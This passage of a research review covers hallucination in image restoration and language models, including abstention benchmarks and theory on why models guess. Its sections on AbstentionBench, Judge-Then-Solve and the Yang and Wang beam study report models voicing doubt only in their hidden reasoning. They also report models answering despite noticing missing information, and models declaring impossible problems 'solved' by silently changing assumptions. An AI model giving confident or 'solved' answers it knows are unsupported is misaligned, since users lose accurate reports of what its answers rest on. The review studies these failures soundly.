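A developer can also choose a point between the two ends of the curve. Freirich and colleagues prove that weighted averages of the posterior mean and the best perfectly realistic output reach every such point. Zilberstein and colleagues train one model with a setting that moves between the two ends. They prove that it follows the best curve exactly when removing noise from simple bell-curve data, and they observe similar behaviour on photographs of faces.

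### Realism judged beside the evidence

In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) use a stricter standard of realism. They compare the distribution of outputs with the posterior for each piece of evidence, and P is the average difference, so a larger P again means less realism. Only posterior sampling is perfectly realistic by this standard, because P = 0 requires the two distributions to match for every piece of evidence.

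They measure uncertainty by entropy power,

N(X) = (1/2πe) e^(2h(X)/d),

where h is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and d is the number of dimensions. For a single bell-curve variable, the entropy power is simply the variance. The inherent uncertainty of a problem, N(X|Y), is the entropy power of the truth X given the evidence Y. The uncertainty of a method is the entropy power of its error given the evidence, N(X̂ − X|Y).

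Their main result is that under perfect realism (P = 0), the entropy power of the error is at least twice the inherent uncertainty. The error in this case is the difference between two independent draws from the posterior. By a standard inequality, the entropy power of that difference is at least the sum of the draws' entropy powers, each of which equals the inherent uncertainty.

The single unknown number with noise of variance 1 illustrates this. The posterior variance is 0.5, so the inherent uncertainty is also 0.5. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues consider outputs that add random noise to the posterior mean, and derive the lowest uncertainty for each level of realism:

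U(P) = 0.5 [1 + (P + 1 − √((P + 1)² − 1))²].

At P = 0 the added noise must have the same variance as the posterior, so the minimum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. It falls to about 0.54 at P = 1 and approaches 0.5 as P grows.

The middle value needs a correction because the derivation uses standard deviations where the usual definition of the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence has variances. With variances, the square on the inner bracket disappears and the minimum at P = 1 is about 0.63. The values at the two extremes stay the same.

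For images, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues derive a similar factor, which falls from 2 at perfect realism towards 1 as realism is relaxed. They conclude that the trade-off is harsher in high dimensions. At P = 1, their factor is 1.04 for one dimension and 1.91 for a thousand. Part of this difference arises because the divergence they use adds up over independent pixels, so P = 1 spread over a thousand pixels allows each one only a thousandth of the total deviation.

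They also treat uncertainty as a measure of hallucination, which goes further than the theorem does. Entropy power measures the spread of the errors, not their size. A rule that outputs "1,000" for every reading has an uncertainty of 0.5, the lowest possible, because a fixed answer adds no spread. A network that draws the same false cyst every time it receives the same scan also has the minimum uncertainty. The theorem shows how much uncertainty a method must add to reproduce the whole range of possible answers, but it doesn't show that a method with lower uncertainty hallucinates less.

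The experiments tested fourfold enlargement of photographs from BSD100, a standard test collection, and inpainting, which means filling in missing regions. The enlargement methods ranged from older networks trained for accuracy to diffusion models, while the inpainting methods were all diffusion models. Neural networks trained to rate image quality scored the realism. No method in either task combined high realism with low uncertainty, and among the methods closest to doing so, small gains in realism came with large increases in uncertainty. Higher uncertainty also generally came with higher distortion.

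These results fit the theory but do not test it closely. The quality raters judged the output alone, while the theorem concerns outputs seen beside the evidence. Entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so the researchers substituted an upper bound, the geometric mean of the error's variances in different directions. Mean squared error is essentially the ordinary average of the same variances, so some of the link between uncertainty and distortion comes from this substitution. A more direct estimate on 9-by-9-pixel patches did show the same trends. *CHEM* (2025) adds the practical objection that the measure rates a whole model and cannot locate the regions of an image at high risk of hallucination.

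### Keeping the realism and limiting the damage

If a realistic output must contain invented detail, a developer can limit the invention to what the evidence leaves open. Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025), in *Trustworthy Image Super-Resolution via Generative Pseudoinverse*, do this when enlarging images of faces from 16 by 16 pixels to 128 by 128. They first train a reversible network to split a sharp image into its small version and a code for everything the small version leaves out. A diffusion model then generates only the code, and the reversible network combines it with the user's small image. Changing the code should not change the small version.

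Shrinking the outputs again gave a consistency error of 0.31 × 10⁻⁵ with 7 generation steps and 0.06 × 10⁻⁵ with 100, compared with 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ for the best competing method. But as consistency improved, accuracy against the true faces fell from 24.09 to 23.16 decibels on PSNR, where higher is better.

Floros and colleagues describe consistency as necessary for trust, but it is not sufficient, either here or for brain scans. For each value the small image fixes, the model supplies 63 more, so a perfectly consistent face can belong to the wrong person. The method also suits cases with negligible noise, since it reproduces the small image as given.

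Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, try to make the invented part more cautious. They call meaningful content a hallucination if the reconstruction method introduces it and it is unfaithful to the true image, whether or not anyone labels it as a guess. They start from diffusion posterior sampling, the method that HalluGen also builds on, and argue that unsupported detail can enter when the prior changes the image, before the correction towards the measurement. They therefore change only the prior's step:

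1. Find the direction in which the prior would move the current noisy image.
2. Move a short way in the opposite direction, and compute the change that the prior proposes from there.
3. Apply that change to the original noisy image.
4. Correct towards the measurement by the usual rule.

The main test used 1,000 photographs of faces, each with a square covering about a quarter of the image. PSNR rose from 19.72 to 20.40, but FID, which compares the statistics of the outputs with those of real images, worsened from 45.4 to 50.4. Two tests with blurred faces showed the same pattern, with smaller gains in PSNR. One would expect this pattern from a move along the trade-off, so the scores do not establish that the method avoids the trade-off.

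Three people also compared the old and new outputs for each image. The next table shows the number of images on which a majority preferred one method.

| Task on faces | Could readers see the true image? | New method | Old method | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing square | No | 68 | 6 | 926 |
| Missing square | Yes | 102 | 10 | 888 |
| Gaussian blur | No | 7 | 6 | 987 |
| Gaussian blur | Yes | 25 | 4 | 971 |
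| Motion blur | No | 2 | 4 | 994 |
| Motion blur | Yes | 23 | 5 | 972 |

Jin, Tian and colleagues report that when readers could see the true image, the new method won 102 of the 112 decided cases (about 91%) for images with a missing square. Those wins make up about 10% of the full thousand images. For blurred faces, readers preferred the new method only when they could see the true image, which users of a real system can't. On ImageNet, a broader collection of photographs, the new method won 8 comparisons to 3 for Gaussian blur and 20 to 16 for missing squares, differences that chance could easily explain. The evidence supports a modest improvement when a large part of a face is missing, and little beyond that. The method also doesn't label invented details.

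### The case for several outputs

When only two digits are possible, a system can show both, each with its probability. But for photographs, a handful of random samples can leave out the possibilities that matter.

Cohen, Bahat and colleagues (2023), in *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration*, had a diffusion model fill in missing parts of faces. In one case none of ten samples showed glasses, and in another none of ten showed a closed mouth, although each feature appeared in 2 of 100 samples. At that rate, five random samples have about a 10% chance of including the rare feature, and a user would need about 150 samples for a 95% chance.

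The researchers therefore generated 100 restorations and selected five. The method that worked best picks the first at random, then repeatedly adds the one that differs most from those already chosen, as measured by a neural network's description of the images. Users judged these sets more varied than random ones. In a separate test, users looked for a close match to another restoration from the same model and found one in about 60% of the sets, roughly as often as with random samples. So selecting for variety did not exclude the likely restorations, but five images, whether varied or random, still missed many of the model's restorations.

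Choosing pictures for variety also hides how common each feature is among the samples. Glasses that appear in 2% of samples may appear in one of the five pictures shown, and a viewer could easily take that for a 20% chance. Labeling each picture with the share of the 100 restorations that are closer to it than to any other picture shown would reduce this risk.

Several outputs can also help a system mark uncertain regions. *FixAnything* (2026) describes a model that repairs computer-generated views of a scene built from a few photographs. The researchers ran it five times and measured how much each pixel varied. PSNR was 25.7 decibels on the quarter of pixels that varied least and 14.4 on the quarter that varied most, so the squared error was roughly thirteen times as large on the pixels that varied most.

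But samples can agree too closely with one another. *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) reports a PSNR of 29.84 decibels for single samples of enlarged faces and 30.35 for the average of several samples, a gain of about 0.5. Averaging only two samples from the exact posterior would have cut the squared error by a quarter, a gain of about 1.2 decibels. The smaller gain suggests that the samples shared many of their errors, in which case a user who saw five of them would think the evidence determined more than it did.

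## What does a text determine, and can language models tell?

A written source leaves questions open just as a measurement does, and the definition of faithfulness applies to text with few changes. The evidence is now the source text, and the feasible set contains every situation in which the source is true. A claim is determined if it holds in all of them, contradicted if it holds in none, and undetermined if it holds in only some.

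### Entailment

Suppose a company report states only that annual revenue rose from $10 million to $12 million. Consistent with this statement, customers could have wanted more of the company's products, or the company could have raised its prices or bought a competitor.

| Claim | Where it holds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose 20% | In every situation that fits | Determined |
| Revenue rose because demand was strong | In some of them | Undetermined |
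| Revenue fell | In none of them | Contradicted |

A summary can state the 20% figure as fact even though it does not appear in the report, because (12 − 10)/10 = 0.2 in every situation that fits the report. The claim about demand, like the output (3, 7) from the two-pixel sensor, fits the evidence, but so do competing claims. A summary that presents it as fact contains a hallucination, even if demand was strong.

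Rounding tolerance also limits what the report determines. If the report rounds revenue to the nearest million, the true growth could be anywhere from 9.5% (10.5 to 11.5 million) to 31.6% (9.5 to 12.5 million). The report still determines that revenue rose, but it determines the 20% growth figure only to within about 12 percentage points.

Logicians call the relation between a source and a determined claim entailment. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, write M(f) for the set of situations in which a statement f is true. Then f entails g if

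M(f) ⊆ M(g).

They also give a graded version, which is one minus the probability that f is true and g is false. This is a poor measure of what a source supports. Suppose the sentence about revenue had a probability of only 1% before anyone read the report. "Revenue fell" contradicts that sentence, yet it scores 99% because the sentence was so unlikely to be true. The conditional probability P(g | f), which is the posterior of the earlier sections, correctly gives zero.

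The same idea applies to questions. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, call a question answerable if the text supports exactly one answer. "By how much did revenue grow?" is answerable. "Why did revenue grow?" is not, because the report supports many answers, and neither is "Why did revenue fall?", because the report supports none. These two cases correspond to failures of Hadamard's uniqueness and existence conditions, respectively. In both, the model should abstain from giving a definite answer.

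### Where common knowledge blurs the line

The feasible set depends on which situations count as possible, and people seldom write that down for a text. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the sentence "Paris is in a European country" does not by itself entail that France is in Europe, but it does for a reader who already knows that Paris is in France.

*When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?* (Tay, 2025) tested how language models handle such background knowledge. In one test, the source stated that Lee Kuan Yew was Prime Minister of Singapore from 1 January 1959, and the question was whether Lee was born after 2 January 1959. The answer must be no if nobody takes office before being born. NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about documents, failed this test, while OpenAI's GPT-4o passed.

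In another test, the source was the abstract of a study that measured how often gender-related concepts appeared in the papers a search method found. Asked whether the method would find more papers with male co-authors, GPT-4o and several academic search tools answered yes, although the study had not looked at authors. NotebookLM did not make this mistake. In both tests, a model can reach an answer by adding a premise that the source does not state. The premise about births is certain, but the premise that papers about men have male authors can easily be false. A rule that handles both cases correctly can therefore neither forbid all additions nor allow every plausible one.

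Many cases fall between these two. Tay describes a passage that gives the height of the Eiffel Tower but not its location, and an answer that adds "in Paris". If the task allows basic geography, the evidence determines the answer, but if only the passage counts, "in Paris" is an addition. RAGTruth, a collection of labelled answers that Tay also discusses, labels such additions as hallucinations but tags them separately when they may be true, as when a model adds that a restaurant takes credit cards. Users can then apply whichever rule suits their task.

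In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) rely on the judgment of a "generic reader", who must be willing to affirm that the claim is true according to the document. But a doctor and a patient bring different knowledge to a medical article, so the document may determine the claim for one and not for the other. Si and colleagues also note that people who label such claims often disagree. Their detector gives the same label to claims that contradict the document and claims that the document cannot verify. The three-part definition needs separate labels because undetermined claims, unlike contradictions, can be acceptable.

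### SILICA

Disagreements about background knowledge make it hard to test whether a model recognizes an undetermined question. *SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) avoids these disagreements by writing the entire class of possibilities into each question.

Every question concerns a small invented language with eight features, each of which has two possible values. Four features concern vocabulary. In one example, *helu* and *vuga* mean "fox" and "owl", but the model isn't told which is which, and the same goes for three other pairs of words. The other four concern grammar, such as whether the subject or the verb comes first. The correct response follows from elimination:

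1. Eight two-way choices allow 2⁸ = 256 languages.
2. The question states a logical rule that the language must obey, which leaves 128.
3. It then gives three dictionary facts: *pudo* means "red", *levu* means "see" and *reze* means "dog". Each fact halves the number of languages, from 128 to 64, 32 and finally 16.
4. If all 16 survivors give the same answer to the question, the model should give that answer. Otherwise it should abstain.

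Computer scientists call the set of survivors the version space, and it is the feasible set of this problem. In all 16 survivors, *helu* means "fox", so a model asked for the meaning of *helu* should answer "fox". But the subject comes first in eight survivors and the verb comes first in the other eight, so a model asked about word order should abstain.

The logical rule produces this contrast by checking a condition on the three pairs of words that the dictionary facts settle. If the condition holds, the rule fixes the meaning of *helu*, and if it fails, the rule fixes the word order. Suppose the third fact had been that *reze* means "bear". The condition would fail, all 16 survivors would put the verb first, and *helu* would mean "fox" in eight and "owl" in the other eight. Changing one word of the evidence would therefore reverse both correct actions.

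Xu and Guan prove that if the surviving languages disagree, no method can guarantee the right answer. The proof resembles that of the half-distance bound, with two surviving languages in place of two images.

The full collection contains 12,288 questions in pairs like the one above, with the same rule and facts but opposite correct actions. A model that always answers, or always abstains, is therefore right about whether to answer exactly half the time. The researchers paired the questions because shortcuts had worked on two earlier designs. In the first, a shortcut that ignored the content of the facts predicted the correct action 93% of the time, and in the second, the number of survivors revealed the correct action. In the final version, every shortcut they tried scored exactly 50%. A simple program that reads only the question gets all 12,288 right, so the questions contain everything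 a model needs.

### How language models did on SILICA

The main test used eight models with up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Only four, all from the Qwen2.5 family, followed the required format often enough for their results to count. The next table shows three of them and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, which the researchers ran both with and without written reasoning.

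| Model | Written reasoning | Answered when determined | Answered when undetermined | Balanced strict joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 100% | 100% | 0.249 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 44% | 45% | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 3% | 3% | 0.495 |
| Qwen3-235B | No | about 35% | about 36% | 0.408 |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | about 73% | about 30% | 0.671 |

The approximate rates follow from other scores that Xu and Guan report. Balanced strict joint accuracy averages the share of determined questions that the model answered correctly and the share of undetermined questions on which it abstained. A model that always abstains scores 0.5, so the 32-billion-parameter model's score of 0.495 reflects how rarely it answered. The models that responded at once answered at almost the same rate whether or not the evidence determined the answer. When they answered, they were right about half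 the time, as they would be by guessing.

Written reasoning changed this for the largest model. It answered determined questions far more often than undetermined ones, and about 88% of its answers to determined questions were correct. But it was still unreliable. The researchers arranged the questions in 192 groups of eight, and the model got every question right in only 11 groups, while no other model did so in any group.

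Both size and training seem to matter. A reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote an average of 3,868 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question and gained almost nothing. When the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models wrote out their work, they answered more questions of both kinds, and their scores fell.

These models are weaker than the best of late 2026. The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, and Qwen3-235B, which the researchers ran in compressed form, dates from 2025. Xu and Guan point out that a model allowed to write and run code could enumerate the languages and score perfectly. The poor results are therefore weak evidence of what current agents could do with such a puzzle. SILICA also states the complete class of possibilities and the rule for abstaining, neither of which comes with an ordinary report or article.

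### Insufficient evidence is not low confidence

Confidence is a model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Xu and Guan distinguish confidence from whether the answer is determined, which depends only on the evidence, the question and the class of possibilities.

A model can be rightly confident about something the evidence leaves open. Suppose a report says that revenue rose but does not mention a cause. If nine in ten revenue increases come from strong demand, a calibrated model will give that explanation a probability of 90%, based on its prior rather than the report. A model can also be unsure of something the evidence determines. A report that lists the revenue of 40 branches determines the total, but a model that often makes mistakes in addition should have low confidence in its sum.

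The user can check the sum by calculating it again, but needs another source to find the cause of the increase, because rereading the text will not reveal it. The answer "I'm not sure" does not tell the user which of these to do.

This limits what one can learn from the consistency of a model's answers. Wu and colleagues compared models' answers to a question with and without an irrelevant opening sentence. On a set of arithmetic word problems, their measure of stability gave a correct answer a higher score than an incorrect one about 92% of the time, so stability is useful evidence that a model has calculated correctly. But it does not show that the source settles the question, because a model that explains every increase in revenue by strong demand would also be perfectly stable.

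### AbstentionBench

Real questions seldom come with a list of possibilities, but people can often tell when information is missing. The question "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" has no single answer without the dog's weight, since a 10-kilogram dog needs 50 milligrams and a 30-kilogram dog needs 150. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test made up of 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that are unanswerable.

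The questions fall into six types. Some lack necessary context, like the one about the dog, and some leave the user's intention unclear. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The researchers created some of the questions with missing context by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

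They count a response as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds a caveat or points out what is missing. A clearly labelled guess would therefore count as an abstention, and would also satisfy the disclosure requirement. Another language model scored the responses, and its scores matched human labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, as versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Two models with extra training in reasoning did worse, abstaining 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. They often made up the missing context, and they expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers.

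This result differs from SILICA's, where only a model that wrote out its reasoning did better than chance, probably because the two tests measure different things. SILICA's instructions state when to abstain, and the hard part is working out, over several steps, whether the survivors agree. In AbstentionBench the gap is often obvious, but the ordinary prompt includes no instruction to look for one. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training on problems with checkable answers rewards a definite response. Such training could make a model better at finding gaps but less inclined to report them. In support of this, a system prompt describing when to abstain improved the results of both ordinary and reasoning models.

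### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Gu and colleagues measured these two steps separately. For questions with missing information, they recorded how often a model identified the gap in its written reasoning and how often it abstained in its final answer. They then compared the untrained models with two remedies. One was a prompt telling the model to check first that it had all the necessary information. The other, Judge-Then-Solve, trained the model to begin with a verdict, "answerable" or "unanswerable", and to stop immediately if the verdict was "unanswerable".

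| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| With the prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| With the prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

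The unchanged models answered more than half of the questions in which they had noticed a gap. Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated this, but it also lost some correct answers to ordinary questions. The Qwen model noticed as many gaps with the prompt alone as it did with training. Even after training, it missed more than a quarter of them, so recognizing gaps is still a separate problem.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models and people recognize unanswerable questions. The 83 participants included in the analysis did so well above chance, and took about as long over these questions as over answerable ones. Reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters abstained less reliably than the participants, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The models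 usually identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning. The researchers trained several smaller models with a reward that penalized reasoning beyond that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 study of reasoning models, reports that the models' internal activity reflects whether a problem is solvable, but their answers don't acknowledge when it isn't. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a simple detector that reads such signals, without retraining the model, and triggers a clarifying question when information is missing. In dialogues with models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, it worked nearly as well as a detector given the right labels.

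### Newer models

Models released since AbstentionBench still struggle with questions that have several possible meanings. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes an entry in a competition where models answer questions from supplied passages. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.77 and 0.78 on answerable questions but only 0.32 and 0.34 on underspecified ones. The organizers found that models tend to commit to one plausible interpretation, even when the prompt tells them to ask for more information.

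A high rate of abstention does not show that a model recognizes such cases. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions without a source text, presenting each question once with the correct option and once without it. When the correct option was present, the models abstained on 0% to 63% of the questions. Removing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, so most of the differences between models reflected how readily they abstained in general.

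*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tests some of the strongest models of October 2026 on problems that are impossible rather than underdetermined, so the feasible set is empty. In one type, a steel beam carries a load beyond the point of collapse, and the model has to calculate four quantities, one of which has no valid value after a collapse. In the other, a turbine disk spins faster than its bursting speed. The model can report "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt gives no warning that some problems are impossible.

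| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 |

None of these models wrongly rejected any of the 38 solvable problems. Gemini 4 Argon scored low on beams partly because it returned no answer for 15 problems. The top three results show that current models can detect an impossible request without being told to look for one. They do not show that the same models would notice when a question has several possible answers, because such a question violates no limit.

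Claude Opus 5 calculated the limits accurately when asked for them separately, so poor arithmetic does not explain its failures. Yang and Wang examined 74 replies in which Opus 5, its predecessor Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.8 Flash had accepted an impossible problem. In 27 of them, the model wrote that the load or speed exceeded the limit, or gave a limit below the load or speed, and still reported "solved".

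In another 29, the answers fitted a changed version of the problem. For many of the beams, the models had used the stronger of two steel sections at a support, where standard theory requires the weaker. The original wording did not say which section to use, but the models chose the stronger one only when it made an impossible problem solvable. Under the three-part definition, such an assumption is an invention, and reporting the result as "solved" without mentioning it violates the disclosure requirement. Stating the correct assumption helped only a little, as Opus 5 then rejected 4 of the 20 impossible beams.

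On a new set of designs, the models did much better when Yang and Wang asked only whether the beam could carry the load or the disk could reach the speed. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 that it received, and neither rejected a feasible one. Both had accepted some of the same impossible designs when asked for a full answer. A developer can therefore ask about feasibility in a separate step before requesting any numbers, much as Judge-Then-Solve trains a model to give its verdict first.

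## What is the evidence when a language model answers from memory?

People often ask a language model a question, such as when a little-known composer was born, without giving it a source. The model then has only what it retained from training, which adjusted its parameters to predict an enormous body of text. The simplest way to extend the definition of faithfulness to this case is to treat that text as the evidence. The feasible set then contains every state of the world that could have produced the text.

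If a composer's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, the data do not determine it. They leave 365 dates open (ignoring leap years), although the composer has only one birthday, just as a blurred photograph can leave open which digit is on the paper. A model that replies "14 May" has invented the date, and the reply is a hallucination unless the model adds that it is guessing.

### The posterior hallucination rate

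*Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) estimates how likely a model is to give a wrong answer of this kind. The setting is in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question. This is easier to analyse than an answer from memory, because the evidence is visible in the prompt and training supplies the prior.

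Suppose a prompt shows that 2 becomes 4 and asks what 3 becomes. If the only possible rules are doubling and squaring, the answer is 6 or 9. Let the posterior probabilities be ¾ for doubling and ¼ for squaring. Jesson and colleagues call the hidden rule the mechanism, f. For each mechanism and question x, they choose a set A(f, x) that contains at least a share 1 − ε of the answers the mechanism would produce. An answer outside the true mechanism's set is a hallucination in their sense, whether or not the model labels it as a guess. The posterior hallucination rate is

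h_ε(x) = ∬ 1{y ∉ A(f, x)} dP(y | x, D) dP(f | D),

where D stands for the examples in the prompt and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the puzzle, the model answers 6 three times in four and 9 otherwise. If the rule is doubling, it is wrong a quarter of the time, and if the rule is squaring, it is wrong three quarters of the time. The rate is therefore ¾ × ¼ + ¼ × ¾ = 37.5%. A second example, showing that 5 becomes 10, would rule out squaring and bring the rate down to zero.

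A language model does not report its probabilities for the hidden rules, so the researchers estimate the rate indirectly:

1. Have the model continue the prompt with further examples of its own. "5 becomes 10" would point to doubling, and "5 becomes 25" to squaring.
2. Add these examples to the prompt, sample answers to the question, and find the probability below which only a share ε of them fall.
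3. Sample answers from the original prompt, and count how many fall below that cutoff under the extended prompt.
4. Repeat with new continuations and average the results.

The justification is that an endless run of examples would reveal the mechanism, so a long continuation can stand in for it.

In the main experiment, Jesson and colleagues trained a model on points from random curves so they could compute the true rate. Across 200 new curves, the estimate followed the true rate closely, and both fell as the prompt included more points. The estimate tended to be too low, especially with many points.

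The researchers also tested Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, on six text tasks. The estimate followed the actual error rate when the model classified sentiment, subjectivity or news topics. It did not follow the error rate on the other three tasks, one with pairs of medical questions and two that tested entailment, where the model did little better than random guessing. The method relies on the model's own predictions being close to the correct posterior, so it is least reliable on the tasks the model does worst.

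The formula would still make sense if D were the whole training text and f were the state of the world. But the estimation method needs repeated examples of one rule, and no rule connects the composer's birthday to anyone else's.

### Why error-free training data still lead to errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse such patternless facts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider a base model, which has learned to imitate text but has not been further trained as an assistant, and assume that everything in its training text is true.

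Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Take a test made up of equal parts true statements and random plausible falsehoods, and label a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / false answers) − δ,

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false. If the classifier mislabels 20% of the test, at least about 40% of the output is false. The first correction is tiny for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know".

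The other correction, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the share of the training text that lies above the classifier's cutoff with the share of the model's output that does. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. A classifier can't do well on birthdays that the training text never mentions, since the true dates look just like the false ones.

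The number of facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how many are never mentioned. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: four times for Ada, four for Ben, and once each for Cyd and Dee. Two of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so by a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next mention is of someone new is about 20%. The model may well have memorised Cyd's and Dee's birthdays, but their single mentions indicate how many other people the text has missed.

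With N training examples and a share s of singletons, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

for birthdays. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to s, so the bound leaves little room for improvement.

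The theorem assumes that answers are random and unrelated, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about the same people as often as the training text does. It also depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering from a fixed database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program has a large δ because it abstains far more often than the training text does. People who write about a birthday usually know it, so a model that imitates their writing will tend to give a date for the composer too. The theorem therefore applies to systems that imitate text, and does not rule out training a model to abstain later.

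### Why grading rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage abstention because they typically give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

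They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which would match a threshold of two thirds). A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

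This shows which behaviour the scoring rewards, but not how much of today's guessing the scoring causes. The AbstentionBench results for reasoning models suggest the same thing.

### Would unlimited data be enough?

Two theoretical papers from 2025 seem to disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can persist even in a Bayes-optimal estimator, meaning one with the smallest possible average error. Such an estimator may average several plausible answers and produce one that is not plausible itself, just as averaging an image of a 3 with an image of an 8 leaves grey areas where the digits differ.

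Suppose someone asks for the date of "the festival" in a town that has one on 1 March and another on 1 September, and they are equally likely to mean either. The estimator that minimises squared error returns the midpoint, 1 June, when there is no festival. Liu, Hu and colleagues say that an output δ-hallucinates if its probability or density is at most δ under every hidden cause, which here means under either festival. (This δ is a cutoff for plausibility, unrelated to the calibration term above.) They prove that the optimal estimator does this for infinitely many distributions, which shows that such cases exist but not that they are common.

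A further theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of δ-hallucination under stronger assumptions. The average answers under the different causes must be independent random variables with the same expected value, and they must vary enough compared with the spread of answers under each cause. The bound is a product with one factor for each cause. If the averages are normally distributed, each factor is at most a third, so with ten causes the bound is at most about 0.00002. Liu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose.

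They also state that their results hold for cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. But a model minimizes that loss by matching the whole distribution of answers, not their average. A model that draws from this distribution will say "1 March" or "1 September", both real festival dates. The averaging problem therefore describes image networks trained on squared error better than it describes chatbots. A fixed cutoff also works poorly for long texts, because if a correct answer can be phrased in a million equally likely ways, each version has a probability of only one in a million.

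In one experiment, the researchers trained two language models further on 300 open-ended questions, each with two answers. Afterward, the models' replies resembled common misconceptions slightly more, and the larger model's similarity score rose from 0.19 to between 0.21 and 0.22. The score compares strings of characters, so a change in style could explain the rise.

In the more optimistic paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, published seven months earlier, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) respond to a different argument, a 2024 proof that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. They accept this result but prove that the probability of hallucination can still be made as small as one likes. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have almost no probability, as with the infinitely many possible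 questions longer than a million characters, which people hardly ever ask.

Suzuki and colleagues assume that every training answer is acceptable, that the training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as users' questions, and that there are enough of them. To know in advance how many are enough, a developer also needs a limit on how often long questions occur. The proof uses a program that memorises every training question with its answer and returns a blank for any other question. The researchers present this program as a tool for the proof, not a practical design. With an alphabet of 27 characters, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of up to 20 characters, and the guarantee requires even more training examples than that.

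The memorising program also shows how the results fit together. It returns one stored answer, so it never averages two festivals. When it has seen nearly every question people ask, few facts are missing from its training data or appear there only once, so the minimum error rate of Kalai and colleagues also approaches zero. Real users keep asking about obscure people, so real training data are far from covering nearly every question.

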